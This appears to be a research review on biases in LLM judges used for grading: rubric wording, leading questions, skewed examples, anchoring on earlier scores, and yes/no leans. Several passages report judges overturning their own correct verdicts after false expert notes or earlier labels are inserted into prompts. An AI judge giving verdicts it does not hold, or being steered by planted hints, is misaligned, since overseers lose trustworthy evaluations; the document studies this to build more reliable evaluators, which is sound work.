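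Instructions about strictness can have opposite effects on positive and negative criteria. Chen and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to answer "false" if a response is too general or if matching it to the criterion takes a lot of interpretation. This makes the judge strict about awarding credit but lenient about deducting points, because it may not penalize an error that a response only implies. The Autorubric prompt, by contrast, allows a response to meet a criterion implicitly, but calls for an active error when the criterion is negative.

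A mixed rubric does not automatically cancel a judge's tendency to say "met". Suppose the judge wrongly marks a share ε of unmet criteria as met. On average, the reward changes by

ε × (points for unmet positive criteria − deductions for absent faults) / (all positive points).

With ε at 20%, "Canberra, in 1901" gains 0.2 × 4/10 for the year and loses 0.2 × 5/10 for padding it doesn't contain, so its expected score drops from 0.60 to 0.58. Without the padding criterion, it would have risen to 0.68. But a perfect answer has no unmet positive criteria to offset the false deduction, so its expected score falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The errors cancel only when the missing points equal the avoided deductions, so counting the positive and negative criteria isn't enough to tell whether a rubric is balanced.

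The signs can also be wrong in the rubric itself. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* and found that some of the original criteria had the wrong sign, including one that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. Applying such criteria more accurately makes a judge's scores less valid.

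### What the error rates do not separate

No published error rates for LLM judges seem to separate positive from negative criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three inexpensive LLM judges matched the majority verdict of human raters on 70% to 80% of HealthBench criteria. The judge that Chen and colleagues tested agreed with legal experts on 79% of criteria. Both figures combine positive and negative criteria. The F1 score that Plesner and colleagues use to compare judges also doesn't account for whether a criterion is positive or negative, or for its weight.

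Isolated results suggest that the two kinds of error should be considered separately. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), one judge's explanation correctly described a failure, but the judge then marked the criterion as met, though this could have been a simple slip. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of synthetic chatbot responses, it recognised 70% of the responses that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too wordy. If a rubric relied on this judge to penalise verbosity, the judge would rarely deduct points.

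*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of mixed rubrics. Claude Opus 4.6 produced legal work at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers and GPT-5.4 scored it with rubrics that included deductions. GPT-5.4 gave the better work more positive points, but its deductions offset the gain. Ignoring the deductions made GPT-5.4's scores match the intended order of quality substantially better, but made little difference for the lawyers' scores.

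GPT-5.4 may have misapplied the negative criteria, or it may have noticed real faults that the lawyers missed. The better work also tended to be longer, which gave the judge more text to find fault with. The intended quality levels were also not very distinct, since GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" work to "good" work only 69 times out of 100 in a direct comparison. The result is a good reason to check deductions separately, but it doesn't show whether mixed rubrics are better or worse than purely positive ones. The benefit of mixed rubrics for LLM judges remains untested.

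Measuring these error rates requires enough responses that contain faults. If only 2% do, a judge that never reports a fault is right 98% of the time. Agreement statistics can mislead too. In *Exposía* (2026), which covers the grading of student research proposals, chance-corrected agreement on a criterion for negative points was slightly negative because graders rarely used it and did so for different submissions. If two graders each flag 2 of 100 responses but never the same ones, they agree on the other 96, but their kappa is −0.02.

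Some developers avoid negative criteria. The rubric-writing prompt in *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) requires that a higher score always mean a better response. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) codes each verdict as 1 if the response satisfies a positive criterion or avoids a pitfall, so that 1 is always good. A judge that gives these verdicts directly can't confuse "met" with "good", but every "yes" then favours the response, so nothing offsets a bias towards "yes". Alternatively, the judge can answer a plain question such as "Does the response contain padding?" and a program can recode the answer.

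Until there is better evidence, clear wording seems more important than balance. Negative criteria are easiest to apply when they describe something a judge can point to in the text, such as a wrong date. For omissions, a positive criterion such as "gives the year as 1927" avoids the double negative in "fails to give the right year".

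## Keeping hints about the expected answer out of the question

Clear wording doesn't help much if the prompt also hints at the verdict its author expects. Some hints are in the question itself. "How serious is the error in this answer?" presupposes an error, and "Is this answer accurate?" names only one of the two possible verdicts. Tags such as "don't you agree?" are stronger hints of the same kind. Other hints are in the text around the question, such as example verdicts, an earlier score or a colleague's opinion. These are easier to miss because software often adds them automatically, for instance when it passes one check's result to the next judge.

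### Hints in the question

In survey research, the stem is the part of a question that comes before the answer options. A one-sided stem mentions one view, and a two-sided stem also mentions the alternative. In the 1974 experiment on men, women and politics, the one-sided stem produced about 14 points more agreement than the two-sided one. Adding only "or not" to a one-sided stem changes little, so an evaluation team should spell out the other verdict, as in "Is this answer accurate, or does it contain a factual error?"

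Question wording and order can also sway people in less obvious ways. In *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, people were more favourable to legalising assisted dying when the questions focused on the context rather than the concept. The effect was particularly strong for chronic disease, with mean scores of 3.67 and 2.84. People who answered the most controversial questions first also gave higher scores on the milder ones. Earlier items on a grading form might have a similar effect, for example if labellers judge whether a response is dangerous just before judging whether it is rude.

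Naming an answer in a question strongly affects how language models respond. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models cases from law, finance and medicine, each with four possible answers. In one case, someone wanted to sue a national chain whose local branch had closed, and the right legal category was "courts". The models got a neutral question about which option was right, as well as versions that named one option, such as "Is this a consumer question?"

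The models answered the neutral question correctly 55% to 62% of the time. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy was 80% when the question named the right option and 44% when it named a wrong one. Naming a wrong option misled larger models less often. Accuracy in that case was 28% for Mistral 7B and 55% for Mistral 24B, and 34% for Llama 3.1 8B and 61% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Putting a one-sided reason in front of the loaded question made little further difference (47% with a wrong option named). When a reason favouring a wrong option came with a neutral question, the models were right 74% of the time. That is better than they did with no reason, so these versions were probably easier in some other way, and the result doesn't show that one-sided reasons are harmless.

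The models answered every multiple-choice version of a case correctly in only 1% to 35% of cases. No model answered every yes/no version of any case correctly, but each case had more than 54 of these, and one wrong answer was enough to fail.

These models were answering questions, not grading answers, and they had to reply without reasoning first. If judges behave similarly, "Is this answer accurate?" will seem to work well on a test set of mostly accurate answers, because the verdict it suggests is usually right, and the weakness would show only on the inaccurate ones.

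### Example verdicts

Many judge prompts include a few graded examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, point out that developers usually pick examples of good work, so most of the example verdicts are favourable. They tested the effect on a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. Each prompt contained four examples, and the judge graded the same 200 answers from each of two datasets with every prompt. Two people also graded these answers, and another model settled their disagreements.

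| Favourable verdicts among the four examples | Approved, NExT-QA (%) | Approved, MSVD-QA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Two (first set) | 55.5 | 61.5 |
| Two (second set) | 55.0 | 66.0 |
| Three | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human verdicts, for comparison | 56.5 | 63.5 |

Mostly favourable examples raised the approval rate by 20 to 30 points, but mostly unfavourable ones did not lower it. On NExT-QA, the human graders accepted 113 of the 200 answers and rejected 87. With three favourable examples, the judge approved 94% of the accepted answers and 76% of the rejected ones. With one favourable example, it approved 73% and 38%. Using three favourable examples instead of one made the judge much more lenient (its criterion in signal detection theory was −1.12 rather than −0.16) but hardly worse at telling good answers from bad (its sensitivity was 0.84 rather than 0.93).

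Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the unfavourable examples only cancelled out the judge's existing bias towards approval. But with balanced examples, the judge approved about as many answers as people did, so it had no obvious bias. They also tested only one set of examples for each skew, and the mostly favourable set had a different mix of question types. Four unfavourable examples might have lowered the approval rate after all. There is therefore better evidence that skewed examples can raise the approval rate than that they can't lower it, and all of this evidence comes from one small model.

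### Verdicts from earlier reviewers

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other people's opinions sway judges that can check the work themselves. The four judges graded the work of AI agents and could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge first graded the work three times without any note, and the majority verdict counted. The judge was then given a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

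Across five datasets, the note led judges to reverse some of their correct verdicts: 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% for Qwen3-235B, 28% for GPT-OSS-120B and 38% for Claude Opus 4.7. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records into a database but still failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A panel of three models classified the wrongful changes and found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then overridden it in 75% of Opus 4.7's and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's.

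The next table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that the note overturned, depending on what it claimed.

| Work that the judges graded | Note claimed failure | Note claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 61 | 34 |
| File tasks | 50 | 18 |
| Web research | 53 | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 28 | 5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 21 | 36 |

On four of the five datasets, the judges were easier to persuade to reject good work than to approve bad work. A team that checks only for inflated approval would miss these mistaken rejections. Brown and colleagues suspect that the software repairs were the exception because the agents had often produced passing tests, which are hard to dismiss.

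Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. The judges had no way of knowing that the note was false, and without it they were wrong about a quarter of the time. But they could check the work, and a developer who wants a second opinion gains little from a judge that repeats the first. If the judge reaches its verdict independently, the developer can easily combine the two afterwards.

The effect of a note depends heavily on its wording. In a further test, Sonnet 4.6 looked at failed work and marked which kinds of error it contained. A note asserting that the work contained all the listed errors made the judge mark 65% of those it had previously left unmarked. It marked only 22% when the note said that a reviewer had flagged the errors and that someone should verify them. Assertions from a domain expert had the largest effect (80%) and those from an earlier LLM judge the smallest (38%). Notes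 that used "definitely" had almost three times the effect of notes that used "possibly". Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts across the judges and datasets.

A number in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4, the threshold for acceptance. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and less than 0.3 for the others. The acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

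Labeling a response a "revision" can lower its score even without an earlier score or attempt number. GPT-4.1's average score for one piece of creative writing, chosen because it had shown a large effect, was 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 with the revision label, and 4.36 with the label, earlier score and attempt number. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference for that piece, but for a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. The researchers did not test whether high earlier scores inflate approval.

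Showing a judge an earlier label biases it towards that label. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave 222 business messages that an older classifier had mislabelled to GPT-4.1. It corrected 21.6% of them when it saw only the message and 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label. On another 219 messages, adding a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. A judge that reviews another model's labels should therefore label the items first and see the other labels afterwards, if at all.

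### Telling the judge to ignore the hint

Warnings work only in some cases. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and revision data. On the business messages, this removed the average loss of accuracy. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the warning did not reduce the drop, which was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points.

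Brown and colleagues added one line to Sonnet 4.6's instructions, telling it that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. The share of correct verdicts that the expert's note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. Across all four judges, only about a third of such corrections came from better investigation. In many of the rest, the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right.

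These results support using a warning only when a team can't remove the hint. The line that helped Sonnet 4.6 may also work less well against other hints, because it was written to counter a known one.

### How far current judges still move

Newer judges seem to resist some hints rather well. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran twelve bias tests on five LLM judges from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The judges compared pairs of responses, one of them better than the other. For each test, the researchers changed one thing in the prompt and counted how many verdicts changed. Some verdicts change even when a judge sees the same prompt twice, so they subtracted that number:

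excess = (share of verdicts changed with the cue) − (share changed on a plain repeat).

The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts. In the test with broken reasoning, the verdict should change, so for that test the table shows how many verdicts wrongly stayed the same, with a similar correction for chance.

| Change to the prompt | Hint about the verdict? | Median judge | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
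| Emotional tone in one response | No | 35 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation in the better response | No | 29 | 26 to 35 |
| Padding in the better response | No | 14 | 10 to 19 |
| Invented citation in the worse response | No | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Claim that 60% to 90% of people prefer the worse response | Yes | 5 | 1 to 6 |
| Broken reasoning in the better response | No | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Responses swapped | No | 3 | 1 to 6 |
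| Worse response credited to a famous model, better one to a weak model | Yes | 2 | 1 to 6 |
| Irrelevant remark about one assistant's taste in food | No | 2 | 1 to 7 |
| Note on one assistant's identity, such as "female" | No | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Note that one assistant is a software engineer | No | 2 | −1 to 2 |
| Padding in the worse response | No | 1 | 0 to 3 |

Averaged over the twelve tests, the median judge changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Most of these came from edits to the responses themselves, and some may be justified. The emotional rewrites may have made responses less clear, and a judge has good reason to distrust an invented citation. Only the claimed majority and the model names are hints about the verdict, and they changed between 1 and 6 verdicts per 100. The claimed majority changed 15 per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge.

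Switching to a cheaper type of judge can bring the problem back. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Two built on Qwen3.8-27B changed 26 and 27 verdicts per 100 in response to the claimed majority, while Qwen3.8-27B itself changed 6.

An expert's note might still sway the newer LLM judges, despite their low figures. A claim about popularity is weaker evidence than an expert's review, and the judges' prompt included instructions to be objective and not to favour certain names. The experiments with expert notes and earlier scores also used older models.

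### Cleaning a judge prompt

Suppose a team grades the half-right answer about Canberra with this prompt, followed by three examples that all pass:

> A senior editor approved an earlier version of this answer (score: 4 out of 5). Explain why the answer is accurate, then confirm that it passes: yes or no.

The team could clean it in four steps.

1. **Delete other people's verdicts.** This includes scores, labels, revision numbers, opinions and the names of the models that wrote the responses. Here the whole first sentence goes. If a reviewer has raised a specific point, the prompt can ask the judge to check it ("Check the year") without reporting what the reviewer concluded. A reference answer can stay, because it is evidence about the facts and not about somebody's verdict.
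2. **Rewrite the question.** "Explain why the answer is accurate" presupposes the verdict, and "confirm that it passes" names only one. A better version is "Check each factual claim. Is the answer accurate, or does it contain a factual error?"
3. **Balance the examples.** Half should be rejections, and the approved and rejected examples should cover similar topics and difficulty. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend averaging the results over at least four different sets of examples.
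4. **Test what remains.** The team runs the judge twice with the cleaned prompt and once with a single element added back, such as the earlier score, on the same outputs.

For the last step, the team can use the excess as Lukassen and colleagues define it. Suppose that 8 of 200 verdicts change on the plain repeat. With the earlier score added, 24 change, 20 of them from rejection to approval and 4 the other way. The excess is (24 − 8)/200, or 8 points. The approval rate has risen by (20 − 4)/200, also 8 points, with a margin of error of

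1.96 × √(24 − 16²/200) / 200 ≈ 4.7 points.

The two measures can differ. If an element turns 12 approvals into rejections and 12 rejections into approvals, the approval rate stays the same, but the excess still shows that the element had an effect.

The team should test each hint in both directions, for example with an earlier score of 1 and then with one of 5, because a hint that matches the verdict the judge would have given anyway won't change it. The team should also repeat the test whenever it switches judges, since Opus 4.7 reversed more than three times as many correct verdicts as Sonnet 4.6 did in response to the same note.

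An element that changes the judge's verdicts may make them more or less accurate. If experts have already graded the outputs, the team can check by comparing the true positive and true negative rates with and without the element. An element that raises both rates is giving the judge useful information and may be worth keeping. If one rate rises while the other falls, as with the mostly favourable examples, the element has probably just made the judge more lenient or more strict.

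## Testing an LLM judge with a question and its opposite

Even when a prompt contains no hints, its wording can change the verdict. A team can measure this effect by asking an LLM judge about each item twice, once with the question and once with its opposite. The same judge can answer both because it starts each call afresh, whereas a person might remember the first question.

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers with "Is this answer accurate?" and then, in separate calls, with "Is this answer inaccurate?"

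| | "Inaccurate?": yes | "Inaccurate?": no |
|---|---|---|
| "Accurate?": yes | 8 | 50 |
| "Accurate?": no | 38 | 4 |

The judge contradicts itself on 12 items, 8 with a double yes and 4 with a double no, so its inconsistency is 12%. It says "yes" 104 times in 200 answers, a yes rate of 52%. A perfectly consistent judge says "yes" exactly once per item, so its yes rate is 50% whether the answers are good or bad. The distance from 50% is the judge's lean:

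lean = (double yeses − double noes) / (2 × items) = (8 − 4)/200 = 2 points.

Both figures are needed. A judge that flips a coin has a yes rate of 50%, which looks perfect, but it contradicts itself on half of the items. The inconsistency rate alone doesn't show whether a judge leans toward yes or no. It would still be 12% with 6 double yeses and 6 double noes, but then both wordings would give the same approval rate, instead of 58% for the first and 54% for the second. Inconsistency matters most to a team that wants to train on individual verdicts, and the lean matters most to one that only reports an approval rate.

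The lean is half the gap that survey researchers report. In the seven survey studies that counted double answers, people had an inconsistency of 32% and a lean of +6 points.

A hundred items are too few to detect a lean of 2 points. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.12 − 0.04²) / (2 × √100) ≈ 3.4 points,

where 0.12 is the inconsistency and 0.04 is the share of double yeses minus the share of double noes. With 1,000 items it would be 1.1 points. And a judge can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, which only a comparison with human labels will reveal.

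### Fourteen judges on four tasks

In January 2026, Hwang and colleagues published a test of this kind on 14 judges. The judges checked 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 1,000 texts for toxicity and 1,000 sentences for grammar. They also checked 300 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules. Hwang and colleagues told the judges to think step by step before answering.

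The table gives the results for seven of the judges. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. They give larger tasks more weight, as the lean does, so they don't add up exactly to the average inconsistency.

| Judge | Average inconsistency (%) | Lean (points) | Double yeses (%) | Double noes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | −0.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | −1.4 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
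| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0 | +2.2 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | −0.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | +2.4 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5 | −18.2 | 11 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3 | +0.2 | 32 | 31 |

Llama 3.2 1B was the most inconsistent of the 14 judges, but it had almost no lean, with a yes rate of 50.2%. A team that chose a judge only by how close its yes rate was to 50% would have picked this one.

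All four Llama judges leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI judges towards "no". The scores appear to be measured from a yes rate of 50%, so a negative score like GPT-5's means that the judge said "no" more often than "yes". The main text of the paper describes the scores as "mean-centered", which could mean that a negative score only marks a judge as less agreeable than the other 13. But the formula in the appendix subtracts a fixed number, printed as 5, which is apparently a misprint for 0.5. The scores also average −1.3 points across the judges, whereas they would average zero if they were centred on the judges' own mean.

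The large judges lean only slightly, though. GPT-5's lean is probably not due to chance, since the margin of error with 3,300 items is about 0.4 points, but it is less than a quarter the size of the human lean and goes the other way.

Averaged over the 14 judges, inconsistency was highest for jailbreak detection, at 25.5%, followed by truthfulness at 25.1%, toxicity at 17.6% and grammar at 17.0%. The gap between jailbreaks and toxicity was proportionally larger among the four OpenAI judges, at 9.8% and 3.6%. The jailbreak question asked whether a response gave "actionable, concrete guidance", which is a matter of degree, so many responses were probably borderline.

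A judge's consistency on one task poorly predicts its consistency on another. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar items and 71% of the toxicity items.

Randomness explains little of the inconsistency, at least for GPT-5-mini. When Hwang and colleagues ran the model three times on identical prompts, 0.8% of its verdicts disagreed, compared with 5.7% for opposite wordings.

### A lean towards "no" or towards rejection

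In an earlier test of five models on legal texts in English, German and Polish, Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards answering "no", regardless of what "no" meant for the question. The wording also affected answers in German and Polish, but with no clear pattern. Tjuatja and colleagues had also found no consistent pattern in 2024. According to Braun, they turned survey questions into yes/no questions by adding ambiguous phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and they tested models from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3.

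Braun's counts fit another conclusion better. The next table gives the percentage of the 3,394 English answers that rejected the statement being tested, such as "this clause is valid". To reject it, a model had to answer "Void" to the neutral question, "no" to the next two questions and "yes" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The last column combines the "agree" and "disagree" questions.

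| Model | "Valid" or "Void"? | Is it valid? | Do you agree? | Do you disagree? | Yes rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1 | 41.0 | 32.9 | 59.0 | 63.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20.3 | 61.5 | 58.3 | 78.4 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.1 | 29.3 | 24.7 | 52.7 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.9 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 92.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 49.1 |

A "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts the clause, so the right comparison is with "Valid" answers to the neutral question. Braun instead compares the number of "no" answers with the number of "Void" answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" 1,390 times, and it answered the neutral question with "Valid" 2,915 times and "Void" 479 times (or their equivalents in the other tasks). Compared with "Void", "no" answers appear to increase sharply, but compared with "Valid", the model said "no" less than half as often as it should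 have.

All five models rejected the statement more often in each of these yes/no formats than in the neutral choice, which suggests a lean towards rejection, whether the answer expressing it is "yes" or "no". When the "agree" and "disagree" questions are treated as opposites, four of the five models also leaned towards "yes", by 10 to 15 points.

The order of the options may account for part of this. Braun always put "Valid" before "Void" and "Yes" before "No". If the models favoured the first option, they would choose "Valid" too often in the neutral question and "yes" too often in the "disagree" question. The first error would make the yes/no formats look stricter than they are, and the second would produce a yes rate above 50% even if the models had no preference for the word itself. Order isn't a complete explanation, because "Yes" also came first in "Is it valid?", so the preference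 for the first option would have to be weaker there than in the neutral question. Reversing the options in half of the prompts would have shown whether order had this effect. Braun also tried only one prompt for each format.

GPT-4o's results show that the test with opposites can miss an effect of question wording. Its yes rate was nearly perfect, and it rejected about the same share of statements whether the question said "agree" or "disagree", but that share was around 20 points higher than in the neutral choice. A team should therefore also run a version that names both verdicts. If the approval rate differs, human labels can show which version is more accurate.

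### Writing the opposite question

The result also depends on how the team words the opposite question. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short logic problems, such as whether someone who must be at a party will probably be there. They worded the negative question in two ways that had the same right answers, one using "incorrect" or "invalid" and the other using "not correct" or "not valid".

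Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "yes" to 23.5% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 84.5% of those with "not correct" or "not valid". Its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% with the first wording and 33.6% with the second. "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, like "Isn't it correct that...?", and many of these answers may be reasonable if the question is read that way. Hasan and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, which probably made the problem worse.

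An evaluator who used "not accurate" as the opposite of "accurate" might therefore conclude that the judge is acquiescent when the real problem is an ambiguous question. This ambiguity also weakens the comparison between tasks in Hwang and colleagues' study, which used "not truthful", "non-toxic", "incorrect" and, for jailbreaks, "avoid" as opposites. Some of the differences between tasks may come from the form of the negation.

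A scoring mistake can make a consistent judge appear to contradict itself. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) explain that they withdrew the first version of their benchmark, in which judges had seemed to reverse their verdicts when the wording changed, because of such a mistake. One template asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "NO" meant that it was accurate. The scoring treated "YES" as the same verdict in every template, so it recorded a contradiction when a judge answered both versions correctly. The apparent flip rate was almost identical for every judge, which exposed the mistake, because a real weakness would probably vary between strong and weak models.

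The rebuilt benchmark shows how often a judge's verdict changes when a question is reworded but still asks for the same thing, for example from "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?" Across 24 judges, such rewording lowered agreement on factual items by an average of 5.7 points, after subtracting the judges' disagreement with themselves on identical prompts. The benchmark contains no opposite questions, so it can't measure acquiescence.

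Some of the inconsistency between opposite wordings must therefore be ordinary sensitivity to phrasing. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B on items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which allows a rough comparison. The model changed 4.8% of its verdicts when Bellibatlu and colleagues rephrased the question without reversing it, and gave contradictory verdicts 15.5% of the time when Hwang and colleagues reversed it. The items and prompts differed, but most of the inconsistency seems to come from reversing the question.

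Subtracting a judge's disagreement with itself can make an erratic judge seem insensitive to wording, because its answers to identical prompts already differ so often that rewording can add little disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

They also group judges by the company that trained them, because related models tend to share the same weaknesses. With this grouping, two of their four tasks no longer show an effect that is reliably large enough to matter. Hwang and colleagues' 14 judges come from only three companies or model families. All four Llama judges lean towards "yes", but this is weaker evidence about judges in general than four results from unrelated judges would be.

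### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

When a judge answers "yes" too often, it may favor the word itself, the option that comes first or an affirmative verdict. Asking only a plain question and its opposite can't separate these causes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates them by varying each one independently. The study made about 1.35 million calls to ten models in 23 configurations, with different amounts of reasoning. The questions concerned 20 moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying.

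Each model answered "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same course of action. For each order of the options, Huang calculates

d = (share endorsing when asked "approve") − (share endorsing when asked "oppose"),

where answering "no" to "oppose" counts as endorsing. This is the same gap as in the survey experiments, so d is twice the lean and runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

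The next step is to list "yes" first in one set of prompts and "no" first in another. A pull towards the word "yes" raises d in both sets. A pull towards the first option raises d when "yes" comes first and lowers it when "no" does. So

d (yes first) = word + position,

d (no first) = word − position,

and therefore

word = [d (yes first) + d (no first)] / 2,

position = [d (yes first) − d (no first)] / 2.

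For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off, d was −0.91 with "yes" first. The word accounts for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, so the model favored "no" and the last option. With "no" first, the position effect favored "yes" instead, and d was −0.70 + 0.21, or −0.49. The model said "yes" about 5% of the time when "yes" came first and about 26% when it came last. These figures are approximate because many of the model's answers did not fit the required format, including 44% of its answers to the "oppose" wording with "no" first.

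The word term still mixes the attraction of the word "yes" with that of an affirmative verdict. To separate these, Huang replaced the answers with letters. In half of the prompts A stood for "yes" and B for "no", and in the other half the letters were swapped. Combined with the two verbs and the two orders, this makes eight versions of each question. Across the eight, the affirmative verdict is A as often as B and comes first as often as last, so neither the letters nor the order can favour it. What remains is the pull of the verdict:

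verdict = (share of affirmative answers) − (share of negative answers).

GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, looked almost unbiased in the yes/no format when it did not reason first. Its d was −0.08 with "yes" first, and the word term was −0.03. With letters, the verdict term was +0.42, so it gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with a verdict term of only +0.04.

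Huang concludes that some of the models with the largest hidden bias pass balanced yes/no tests. This matters less for a team that only asks yes/no questions. If Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict is also present in the yes/no format, a bias towards the word "no" must cancel it, so the approval rate is about right. Switching to letters or numbers can skew the approval rate, because the bias towards the word "no" no longer offsets the bias towards the affirmative verdict. Letters aren't fully neutral either, because the prompt still explains that A stands for "yes".

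Luna's result also depends on the verbs. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the verdict term shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the confidence intervals included zero. The study had at most 18 dilemmas for each comparison, so its estimates are less precise than you would expect from the number of calls.

Letting the models reason first reduced some of the biases. Sonnet 4.5's d moved 0.70 closer to zero with a reasoning budget. Luna's verdict term fell from +0.42 to +0.22 at its highest effort setting, but its d barely changed (−0.09), so a team that tracked only d would have missed Luna's improvement.

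Which items a team tests matters as well. Huang models the chance of endorsing a course of action as

σ((stance ± m)/s),

where σ is the logistic function, stance runs from −1 to +1, m is the strength of the bias and s is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other. The plus sign applies when the bias favours endorsement, and the minus sign when it opposes it. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.3. When the model is undecided (stance 0), the two wordings produce endorsement rates of 66% and 34%. When it strongly favours the action (stance 1), they produce 98% and 94%. The same bias causes a gap of 32 points on a borderline item and about 5 on a clear one, so a judge can pass a test made up of easy items and still be unreliable on hard ones.

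The share of borderline items varied widely between models in Huang's study. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only 3 of the 18 main dilemmas, while Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off was close to undecided on all 18. The share may be different again in grading, because factual claims, unlike moral dilemmas, usually have agreed right answers. If few of a judge's cases are borderline, the pulls will change fewer of its verdicts. Nobody seems to have published the same decomposition for grading.

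### Which way models lean

Elkins and Chun (2026) also used moral dilemmas in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asking 16 models whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" do something. The table shows all the studies' results on the same scale, where the lean is how many percentage points the yes rate is above or below 50%. For the survey respondents and for Elkins and Chun's models, "agree" counts as "yes".

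| Respondents | Questions | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| People in seven survey studies | Opposite statements | +6 |
| GPT-4o (Hwang and colleagues) | Four grading tasks | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o (Braun) | Legal texts, English | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Hwang and colleagues) | Four grading tasks | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Braun) | Legal texts, English | +15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Hasan and colleagues) | Logic problems | +5 |
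| Claude Opus 4.7 (Hasan and colleagues) | Logic problems | −12 |
| Four small open-weight models (Elkins and Chun) | Moral dilemmas | −27 |
| Eight US commercial models (Elkins and Chun) | Moral dilemmas | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off (Huang) | Moral dilemmas, both orders | −35 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning (Huang) | Moral dilemmas, both orders | −1.5 |

The figures come from different prompts, so small differences between rows mean little. But some models in the table lean strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no, and Llama 3.3 70B's lean varies from 2 to 15 points. No standard correction, such as subtracting 5 points from every approval rate, could work for all of these models, so a team has to measure its own judge's lean on its own task.

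In the dilemmas, someone who thinks an action is allowed but not required can answer "no" to both "should" and "should not" without contradiction. Elkins and Chun found only one such view among 198 hand-coded responses, so this explains little of the lean toward "no".

### Free-text verdicts

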